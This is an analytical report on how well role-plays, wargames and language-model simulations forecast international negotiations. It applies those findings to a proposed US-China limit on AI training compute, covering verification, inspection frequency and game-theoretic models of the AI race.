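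Groups that sought international agreement in a crisis often ran out of time. This happened in the last turns of Intelligence Rising, in the AI Futures game in which China wanted a pause, and in the European cabinets. In the other AI Futures game, though, the United States led the other countries to a pause in time. Organisers choose when an exercise begins, and most start just before something dramatic happens, because a calm period would be dull to play. The exercises are therefore good evidence that an agreement is hard to improvise in a crisis, but they provide much less evidence about whether governments would use a longer period well. Intelligence Rising does cover several simulated years, and its players mostly didn't use them well.

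Players also repeatedly lacked reliable information about the other side or the technology. Much of this was built into the scripts, since players who knew all the facts would have little to discuss. But the participants came up with their own requests. American participants asked for the ability to check claims about AGI and trace cyberattacks, and European officials asked for independent testing of AI models.

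The behaviour of the leading side is harder to interpret, because in two of the exercises the organisers largely determined it by setting the leader's goals. In Intelligence Rising, the leaders didn't stop at the last step, but the victory conditions rewarded them for continuing. In the AI Futures exercise, a leader did stop, but its instructions had made it cautious. In Two Moonshots, the participants instead brought their own opinions about the dangers, and they were divided.

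The portrayal of China may be the weakest part of all these exercises. Players in Intelligence Rising portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the facilitators became more comfortable with China winning a race. But most players were from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They also admit that confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. The facilitators learned mostly how educated Westerners imagine China would behave.

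## How well do simulations predict what governments do?

Researchers can check a simulation by staging a past dispute with players who don't know how it ended, but few have done so. In the main series of tests, groups of students who acted out a conflict reached the real decision about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as experts who only thought about it. However, just one of those conflicts was between governments, and the tests covered only role-plays.

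### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting six real conflicts, including a strike threat by American football players and a nurses' pay dispute. Everyone read the same description of a conflict and chose from the same short list of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, used their own judgement. Another 21 were game theorists. The remaining 933, also mostly students, role-played the conflicts. Each read one role and bargained in character with the others until the group reached a decision or ran out of time, and the group's decision was used as its forecast.

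Across six cases, the role-plays were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using their own judgement 28%, compared with 27% for random guessing. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, noted that one case, a drug company board's decision about its own product, had no second party to bargain with. The game theorists did better than the role-players on that case (84% to 76%). Without it, the game theorists scored about 28% and the role-players 61%.

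*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped that case and added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had said they could forecast. One was the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. Syria was filling a new reservoir, and both armies were massing on the border. The table shows the share of correct forecasts.

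| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel plant investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
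| Iraq and Syria, water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. The order stays the same when near misses get credit. Five raters scored how useful each forecast would have been on a ten-point scale, and the averages were 6.6 for role-play, 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for a random choice.

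One role-play is still wrong almost four times in ten, which matters for exercises that run only once. But if each group is right 60% of the time and the groups err independently, the majority of nine groups is right about 73% of the time. In Green's data, the most common decision among the groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, where most groups expected some compromise but the government gave in to the artists' demands. More groups would not have helped there, because most erred in the same direction.

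People don't expect role-play to predict this well. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and mediators, how accurate game theorists and role-play would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. In an earlier case, managers at a New Zealand electricity company role-played their competitors but ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about the market. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

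### Why thinking hard isn't enough

People often advise negotiators to consider how the other side sees a conflict. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested that advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think through how each party would see the situation and then forecast its decision. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

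Experts who used no special method did no better. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in an earlier study by the same two researchers, experts scored 32% and undergraduates 29%. Knowing the subject and imagining the other side's position apparently add little. Simulation's gain in accuracy seems to come from the exchange itself, in which each player has to respond to unplanned offers and refusals.

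### What the scores leave open

The evidence about governments comes mainly from the Euphrates dispute, since most of the other cases were about pay or business. Nine of the ten role-play groups predicted the outcome correctly, but so did six of the eight game theorists, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Half the students who used only their judgement were also right.

The studies are also a weak test of game theory. Green wrote to 558 game theorists for the first study, and only 21 made forecasts. When five economics students rated how far the experts' explanations applied game theory, the average was 2.2 out of 10. Green acknowledges he has no evidence that any of the experts built a formal model. He therefore compared role-play with the judgement of game theorists, many of whom don't think their theory can forecast single events. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students,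 Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student review, summarises another objection from the economist Gary Bolton, who argued that a designer needs some game theory to set up a good role-play.

Green might also have picked conflicts that were unusually hard to judge, but Armstrong found that role-play reduced errors by 48% in the three easiest cases and 50% in the three hardest. Armstrong was not a neutral referee, because he had supplied four of the six cases and most of the earlier data. With the journal editor's permission, he had also told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. Both men asked for outside checks, and in *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study.

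For treaties, the short list of options may be the biggest limitation. Forecasters chose among about four possible decisions, and for most conflicts Green or Armstrong had compiled the list after the conflict was over, whereas governments write their own options. Every case also ended with a single decision, so the scores don't measure whether role-players can forecast who will keep an agreement five years later. The scores also don't measure the predictive accuracy of laboratory games played for money, since players in those games see a table of payoffs instead of a country's history and interests.

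### Do officials play like students?

In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) recommends players who somewhat resemble the people they represent. Green's students mostly didn't resemble the people they played, but they still forecast well. In some of the steel company role-plays, Green gave the chairman's part to students who considered themselves natural leaders, and those groups did no better than the rest.

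Experienced people may still bargain differently. Two of Green's groups in the nurses' dispute were made up of professional negotiators, managers and mediators. The student groups typically finished within an hour, but neither professional group had a deal after an hour and a half. Both professional groups did name the real settlement when Green asked what would have happened next. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger study also suggests that experienced people bargain differently.

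In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 people from American policy and business circles, who averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The recruits played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A purely selfish player would accept any positive amount. The recruits rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and the most experienced recruits tended to demand more.

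Simulations with students may therefore underestimate how often talks fail because one side finds the terms insulting. That fits the Amsterdam coalition game, in which players voted down organisations that would have benefited them because someone else would have gained without contributing. The ultimatum game is still much simpler than diplomacy, since it has one issue and one offer, and the players don't report to a minister.

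Climate officials also respond differently from students to scientific information. At the 2015 Paris conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers to estimate future temperatures before and after seeing a summary of climate models' forecasts (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, 2017). The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs. European business students who did the same task started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts. A precise warning that makes student players contribute more may therefore have less effect on treaty negotiators.

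### Simulations that measure the players

Some exercises were not designed to forecast. In World Climate, a role-play from Climate Interactive and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants represent countries or blocs and pledge emissions cuts. The facilitator enters the pledges into a climate model, shows the group how much warming would result, and asks them to negotiate again.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after a climate negotiation role-play (*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, 2018). Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and were more inclined to act, so the exercise seems to teach well. But a group that pledges enough to keep warming to a safe level has done what the facilitator asked, and its members give up nothing and never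 have to carry out their pledges. The surveys don't measure what governments would promise or whether they would comply.

An exercise can also change players' beliefs about what governments will do. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment in which 42 people from an online forum's chat channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half first read a scenario in which they were the US president. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give it control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended a strike.

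| US-China cooperation within 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The combined difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.040). With so few people, it could still be due to chance, and the comparison group read no scenario, so any thought-provoking text might have had the same effect. If the effect is real, it is a reason to be cautious about what people say after an exercise, because the readers became more hopeful without learning anything new about either government. Meanwhile, 38% of them, about eight people, authorised the strike.

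### Language models as negotiators

Language models are cheap to use as players, and several researchers in 2026 examined how they behave in staged conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game in which each side chooses, period by period, whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The payoffs follow a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best when it is the only one to attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version.

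| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

All three changes had the effects that international relations theorists would expect, but this is weaker support than it looks, because language models learn from text that includes those theories. When the models were told which period was last, their output included the explicit argument that attacking is advantageous in the final period, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. On average, they attacked after fewer than two peaceful periods. People seldom follow that logic so strictly, and the students in the ten-round Magdeburg coalition game didn't. Chupilkin presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses and doesn't claim that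 the results generalise to states.

Andric (2026) asked in *Diversity Without Fidelity* whether models reach agreement as often as people do. Five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever remained unresolved. In each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. Andric varied whether the models used their built-in reasoning mode and whether they kept short notes on concessions and open issues. The table covers one model family from Google and one from DeepSeek.

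| What the agents had | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither notes nor reasoning mode | 0 of 90 |
| Reasoning mode | 0 of 90 |
| Notes that they wrote themselves | 84 of 90 |

Adding two OpenAI models barely changed the result. Of 315 runs without notes, 314 ended with the authority deciding. By comparison, American agencies that negotiate a regulation with the affected parties reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Andric treats that figure as a rough marker, since the simulated talks don't copy any real case. But changing one design feature, the notebook, moved the Google and DeepSeek models from never agreeing to almost always agreeing, and neither result looks like what people do.

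The failure was also hard to see from the transcripts. In a scenario about electricity rationing, every run of DeepSeek's model with reasoning switched on ended without a deal. But the model softened its position in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, so the bargaining would have looked lively and varied to a reader.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested four models in 53 environmental scenarios, with agents playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. The study varied whether the agents received a description of their character and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. In 12 scenarios, polluting gave each player the highest payoff, but agents with characters almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. Only two of the models often did so (65% to 90% of the time), and only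 without characters and with visible payoffs. In the scenarios where clean production gave the highest payoffs, removing the characters and showing the payoffs cut one of these two models' share of stable outcomes, in which no player would gain by switching alone, from 96.1% to 16.6%.

The four models were small by current standards, so stronger ones may follow payoffs better. But in a simulation of diplomacy, a stronger model told that it is the Chinese government may still act out what people have written about China, whatever its payoffs are.

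Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, compared a simulated coalition programme with the one the parties actually adopted. They trained models on the 2019 manifestos of Flemish political parties and had the models of three parties negotiate the programme. Provisions that the researchers could trace to a manifesto were more likely to appear in the real programme than ones the models had made up. The largest party was the most influential in all three runs, but a copy of that party's model also drafted the agreement. The underlying model dates from years after 2019, so its training data may have included the real programme. The researchers also chose the governing parties in advance, so they didn't test whether models can predict who joins a coalition.

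Andric explains that a model skilled at negotiating can be a poor stand-in for people because it finds the best move and makes it every time. A realistic stand-in would sometimes concede too late, misread the other side or refuse a decent offer, about as often as people do. Suppose 70 of 100 real delegations would accept a certain deal. A model that always recognises the deal as good would accept it 100 times out of 100, and a thousand more runs would only make that wrong figure look more precise. No simple discount to the simulated results corrects for this, because the errors run in both directions. Andric's agents without notes almost never settled, while Manoranjan and Gaikwad's characters were more public-spirited than their payoffs warranted.

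### A test for carrying findings over

Armstrong advises that role-plays match the real situation in key respects. For agreements on frontier AI, five features seem to matter most: the number of parties, the private gain from defecting, how visible cheating is, how fast the stakes change, and whether losses can be undone. A finding carries over more plausibly when the simulation and the real setting share these features. The subject of the exercise seems to matter less, so a fishing game in which cheating stays hidden may be a better guide to a weapons treaty than a missile game in which everyone sees every move.

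Each feature changed results in earlier experiments or models. The number of parties affects how easily they can punish a cheat, and visibility determines whether they can punish a breach at all. The private gain determines whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The speed at which stakes change limits how much a late warning or deal can achieve. A party that can recover from being cheated can risk trusting first, as many of the missile-game players who ended up disarmed did, but a state facing a successful breakout can't.

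Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review game and the Paris Agreement show how the test works.

| Feature | Pledge-and-review game | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | 5 students with equal resources | Nearly 200 unequal states |
| Private gain from defecting | 55 cents for each expensive chip held back | Differs widely, and is large for exporters of fossil fuels |
| Visibility of cheating | Complete and immediate | Partial, with targets in different units |
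| Speed at which stakes change | Two stages in one session | Decades |
| Can losses be undone? | No, but the loss is €20 | Often not, and the damage is severe |

The two settings differ on all five features, so the experiment's numbers, such as the 19% rise in contributions, shouldn't carry over. The direction of a difference can still help predict whether a result will hold. Review had no reliable effect on contributions in the game even though every player saw exactly what the others gave. Peer pressure is weaker when cheating is harder to see, so this result is more likely to hold for the real treaty than a success would have been. Something outside the five features could still reverse it, such as pressure from voters and journalists, which governments face and students don't.

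The same reasoning applies to comparisons between rules. If a uniform commitment outperforms individual pledges in a laboratory, it may also do so in a different setting, even if both percentages are useless there, provided that the change affects both rules about equally. A difference in private gain or visibility is a bigger threat to the ranking, because it can turn one game into another and reverse the result.

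The test relies on judgement and doesn't produce a probability. A role-play can match a conflict closely and still predict the wrong outcome, as most of the groups did with the Dutch artists. Who plays also matters, separately from the five features. If experienced officials reject unequal terms more often than students do, a finding that students reached a deal should be given less weight, even when every row matches.

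## Which findings carry over to limits on computing power?

No governments have negotiated a compute limit, so the earlier findings can only be compared with proposals for one. The findings about incentives and inspections mostly seem to hold, at least in direction, while those about coalitions and trade pressure hold only in part. None of the exact numbers should carry over.

### A draft agreement

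Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. They note that governments worried about misuse, mass unemployment or war could support the same treaty.

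The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on the council that governs it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other states would therefore have to join, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions.

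| Size of a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

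To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

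That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the ceiling meaningful.

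They also admit that leaving chips in place shortens the time a breakout would take. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on the chips.

### What could inspectors check now?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the tools for checking limits on computing power. Inspectors could immediately start using the simple ones, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips, installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there, interviewing staff and setting up whistleblower programmes.

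Most tools that would reduce how much inspectors need to see still need years of development. A chip could prove its rough location by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. Data centres could keep a register of what their chips have done, and inspectors could check the register by re-running part of the work. Re-running it requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors would probably find it hard to judge a chip's activity from outside signs such as power consumption if the owner was trying to hide it.

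They are more hopeful about two other ideas. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could check that the chip is doing the work its owner declared, and developers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to carry a model's answers to its users, but too slow for the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

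The hardest case is training spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to use this method, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site, so inspectors would have to watch even fairly small data centres. They still think verification is feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough to let inspectors in. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

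### When is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

How much verification a compute limit needs depends on which game the parties are playing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a small model in which two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other, which can still adopt the technology, receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

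Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller than *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

| This country | Rival is careful, *c* = 10 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 10 | Rival is careful, *c* = 30 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 30 |
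|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 70 | 42 | 70 | 22 |
| Accelerates | 78 | 60 | 58 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When *c* is 30, the best choice is to do the same as the rival, so a country should be careful only if it thinks the probability that the rival will be careful too is above 18/*c*, or 60%. If *c* were 20, the threshold would be 90%. Two governments that both fear the race may therefore still race, and inspections could give them the confidence to stop.

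In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country's threat to race if the other does can then keep both from racing, provided that they benefit more before AGI when both hold back than when both race, and that AGI seems far off. The threat is weaker against a government that expects AGI within a year or two, because few rounds would remain in which the other side could retaliate.

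Abraham and colleagues assume identical countries with identical beliefs, and they acknowledge that real governments may read the same evidence differently. Other models predict worse outcomes. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, the stable outcome of a single round is that the United States and China sabotage each other. Possible breakthrough weapons and pre-emptive strikes make matters worse, and only the growing shared risk of catastrophe might create room for cooperation. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides prefer racing to pausing if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and disaster is very unlikely, which leaves nothing to negotiate.

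### Why an agreement has a clock

The RAND model does not cover what happens after the parties agree. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, which it can do less and less as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

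During the pause, the gap in ability stays the same while the number of chips grows, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own within that time.

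Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Reaching that chance in less time takes more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

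| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. The next table shows how far other assumptions move that date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
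|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Gan also found that a more dangerous race can weaken an agreement. When he used his scenario's own estimate, an 80% chance of catastrophe if both race, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart racing was not credible until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Barrett found the same problem in environmental treaties, where punishing a cheater hurts the punishers too much for the threat to be credible.

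The dates should not be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, assumed no false alarms, and treated being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his model, a follower that cheats uses its normal research compute. Under chip tracking, it could use only chips that inspectors had missed, which would probably give the other side more time. A 32% chance of detection deters only a government that weighs average payoffs, and a government that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. To bring that below 50% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 1.56, slightly more than it gains from the agreement.

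Catch-up time falls because chips accumulate. This explanation is more reliable than the projected dates, and it matters for the design of a limit. By Gan's reasoning, a ceiling on each country's total stock of chips would stop the fall, while a ceiling on the size of training runs would not. The draft by Scher and colleagues tracks new chips but mainly limits the size of training runs. Its ban on research would slow a separate fall in catch-up time, the one caused by better algorithms.

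### Five features of a compute limit

| Feature | A limit led by the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Number of parties | Two essential ones at first, nearly everyone later |
| Private gain from defecting | Modest if racing looks very dangerous, perhaps decisive if it doesn't |
| Visibility of cheating | Good at large declared data centres, poor at small or hidden ones |
| Speed at which stakes change | Months |
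| Can losses be undone? | Probably not after a successful breakout |

None of the earlier simulations matches all five rows. The climate games have complete visibility and too many equal parties, and in the laboratory missile games a player who trusted too early lost only a little money. Each finding therefore has to be judged by the features it depends on.

### Nobody knows where the danger starts

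Groups in the chip game almost always cooperated when they knew the threshold, and failed when it could lie anywhere in a wide range. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so a limit on computing power resembles the uncertain version of the game. The finding plausibly carries over, but how strongly depends on the stakes.

In the model behind the chip game, a larger loss from disaster gives states reason to hold back even when they are more uncertain about where the danger begins. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next three tenfold increases in training compute. A state that takes one of those steps alone adds one-third to the probability of disaster, so it should hold back if its loss from the disaster would be more than three times its gain from the step. With six possible steps, the loss would have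 to be more than six times the gain. A government that expects extinction would clearly have reason to hold back in both cases, while one that expects a few serious accidents might not in either case.

AI is a harder case than games with a common pot, because a single training run past the danger point could cause the disaster whatever everyone else does. In those games, contributions add up, so generous players can make up for a free rider.

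Negotiators can still agree on a number, just as most groups of students settled on 150 chips when they knew the threshold. But a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would not set off a catastrophe by itself, so the incentive to comply, which the students got from knowing the threshold, has to come from inspections and penalties.

The results on late warnings probably carry over too. Groups that learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had believed often could not catch up. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

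### One ceiling for everybody

Schmidt and Ockenfels found that parties invested more when they negotiated one common minimum than when each chose its own contribution. The common minimum did better because each side's concession brings a matching concession from the others, which happens with two parties as well as four. A FLOP ceiling is naturally a common number, so this advantage is likely to hold for compute. Without enforcement, parties also invested less than they had committed. That shortfall probably carries over too, and it could be larger for compute because cheating is harder to see.

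A common ceiling on compute would also have a weakness of the common carbon price in the Model United Nations experiment, where reluctant countries could hold down the price for everyone. The government least worried about AI would have the most influence over how high the ceiling was set.

A common ceiling also sets the same limit for countries that are not equally advanced. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped at the same training scale, the United States would still have the better models, and China might see the ceiling as a way to keep it permanently in second place.

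### Would a small coalition be enough?

Barrett's model predicts that a stable coalition is small when there is much to gain from cooperating. A compute limit may begin with such a coalition, since the United States and China could do a great deal together without other countries. In the Amsterdam game, players refused to form an organisation that left someone out. This also fits, because neither country has much reason to accept a ceiling that the other rejects.

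The second half of the prediction, that small coalitions achieve little, carries over less well. In the climate model, nobody can stop outsiders from emitting. AI developers, however, depend on specialised chips that few companies can make. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The draft uses this dependence by denying AI chips to countries that stay out.

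In the climate model, a country outside the agreement only adds its own emissions, whereas one country outside an AI agreement can defeat it by building a dangerous system. If the computing power needed to build such a system keeps falling by two-thirds each year, more countries will be able to do so with chips they already own. A limit between two countries is therefore a plausible first step, but it could not last long unless others joined.

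### Chips as leverage

In Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment, linkage worked reliably only when a large majority had agreed and committed to it. That result plausibly carries over to countries outside a US-China coalition, which depend on imported chips and could not easily retaliate. Those countries could fairly complain that two rivals had written the rules for them.

US pressure on China is different because China can retaliate and do without some imports. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington had reportedly licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to some Chinese firms, but none had reportedly been shipped because Beijing restricted the purchases. Threatening to withhold a product gives a government little leverage if the other side already restricts its companies from buying it.

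China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says economic pressure works only when the dependence is one-sided, the target has no other supplier, and the concession is small enough for the target to accept. It argues that recent American pressure on China has met none of these conditions. The third is the hardest for a compute limit to meet, since economic pressure will not make a government give up something it considers vital to its survival. Chip controls may still help, because they slow China's progress and give Washington something to offer. But the experiment does not support the idea that one large power can force another into an agreement.

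### How often must inspectors look?

The inspection game's formula carries over because it is arithmetic, but its required 20% chance of detection does not, since that figure depends on the payoffs. With Gan's payoffs the required chance is 32%, and in the earlier example of a breakout worth 16 it was 80%. To use the formula, the parties would first have to agree, at least roughly, on how much one of them could gain by cheating.

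As Gan points out, detection also counts only if it comes in time for a response. And a cheating state will choose the site where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at hidden ones. With the original payoffs of 1 and −4, cheating at a hidden site has an expected payoff of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the high detection rate at declared sites doesn't deter it. Finding hidden chips would therefore do more to deter cheating than inspecting declared sites more often.

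### What would inspectors see?

Coe and Vaynman's explanation for failed arms control, that inspections reveal too much, probably carries over more fully than any other finding. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its training methods and its customers' work, some of it military. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak such information. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the information it reveals, so he may understate how hard his agreements would be to reach.

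A register of chips could also serve as a list of targets. The draft lets members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a violator's programme, so a government might fear the register much as the Soviet Union reportedly feared test-ban inspectors.

Timing makes this worse, because the methods that are ready now put inspectors inside the building, while most of those that reveal little are still in development. The limit on connections between chips looks like the best early candidate. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, it would reveal little beyond what inspectors need to know. If governments want a compute limit to be possible in a few years, they could sensibly start by funding the development of these less revealing methods now, which doesn't require them to agree on anything else.

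### Is a limit in both countries' interest?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and policy journal Just Security. Boris Babic and Brian Wong take a similar view in Fortune (2026), comparing the race to a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a paper by Roussel and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that self-interest favours a halt to superintelligence under specific conditions.

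In RAND's model, these claims are correct if *c* is large enough and each side expects the other to comply. They fail in the case that Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes, where both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's victory more. If the gap between *A* and *B* in the earlier example were 200 instead of 60, accelerating would be worth 60, and both countries would race even if each lost 50 by doing so. So the dispute is mostly about the size of a few quantities that nobody has measured, and participants in RAND's exercise disagreed about them.

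*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that doesn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The experiments support the emphasis on enforcement, but not the hope that a warning will be enough to trigger the brakes. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the two governments to discuss slowing development at their September dialogue, but the summit that month produced no such commitment.

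In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in the American national security law outlet Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Gan's model supports their first claim. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8, compared with month 25.7 if the follower would get 55%. Their second claim is subject to the problems with leverage described above.

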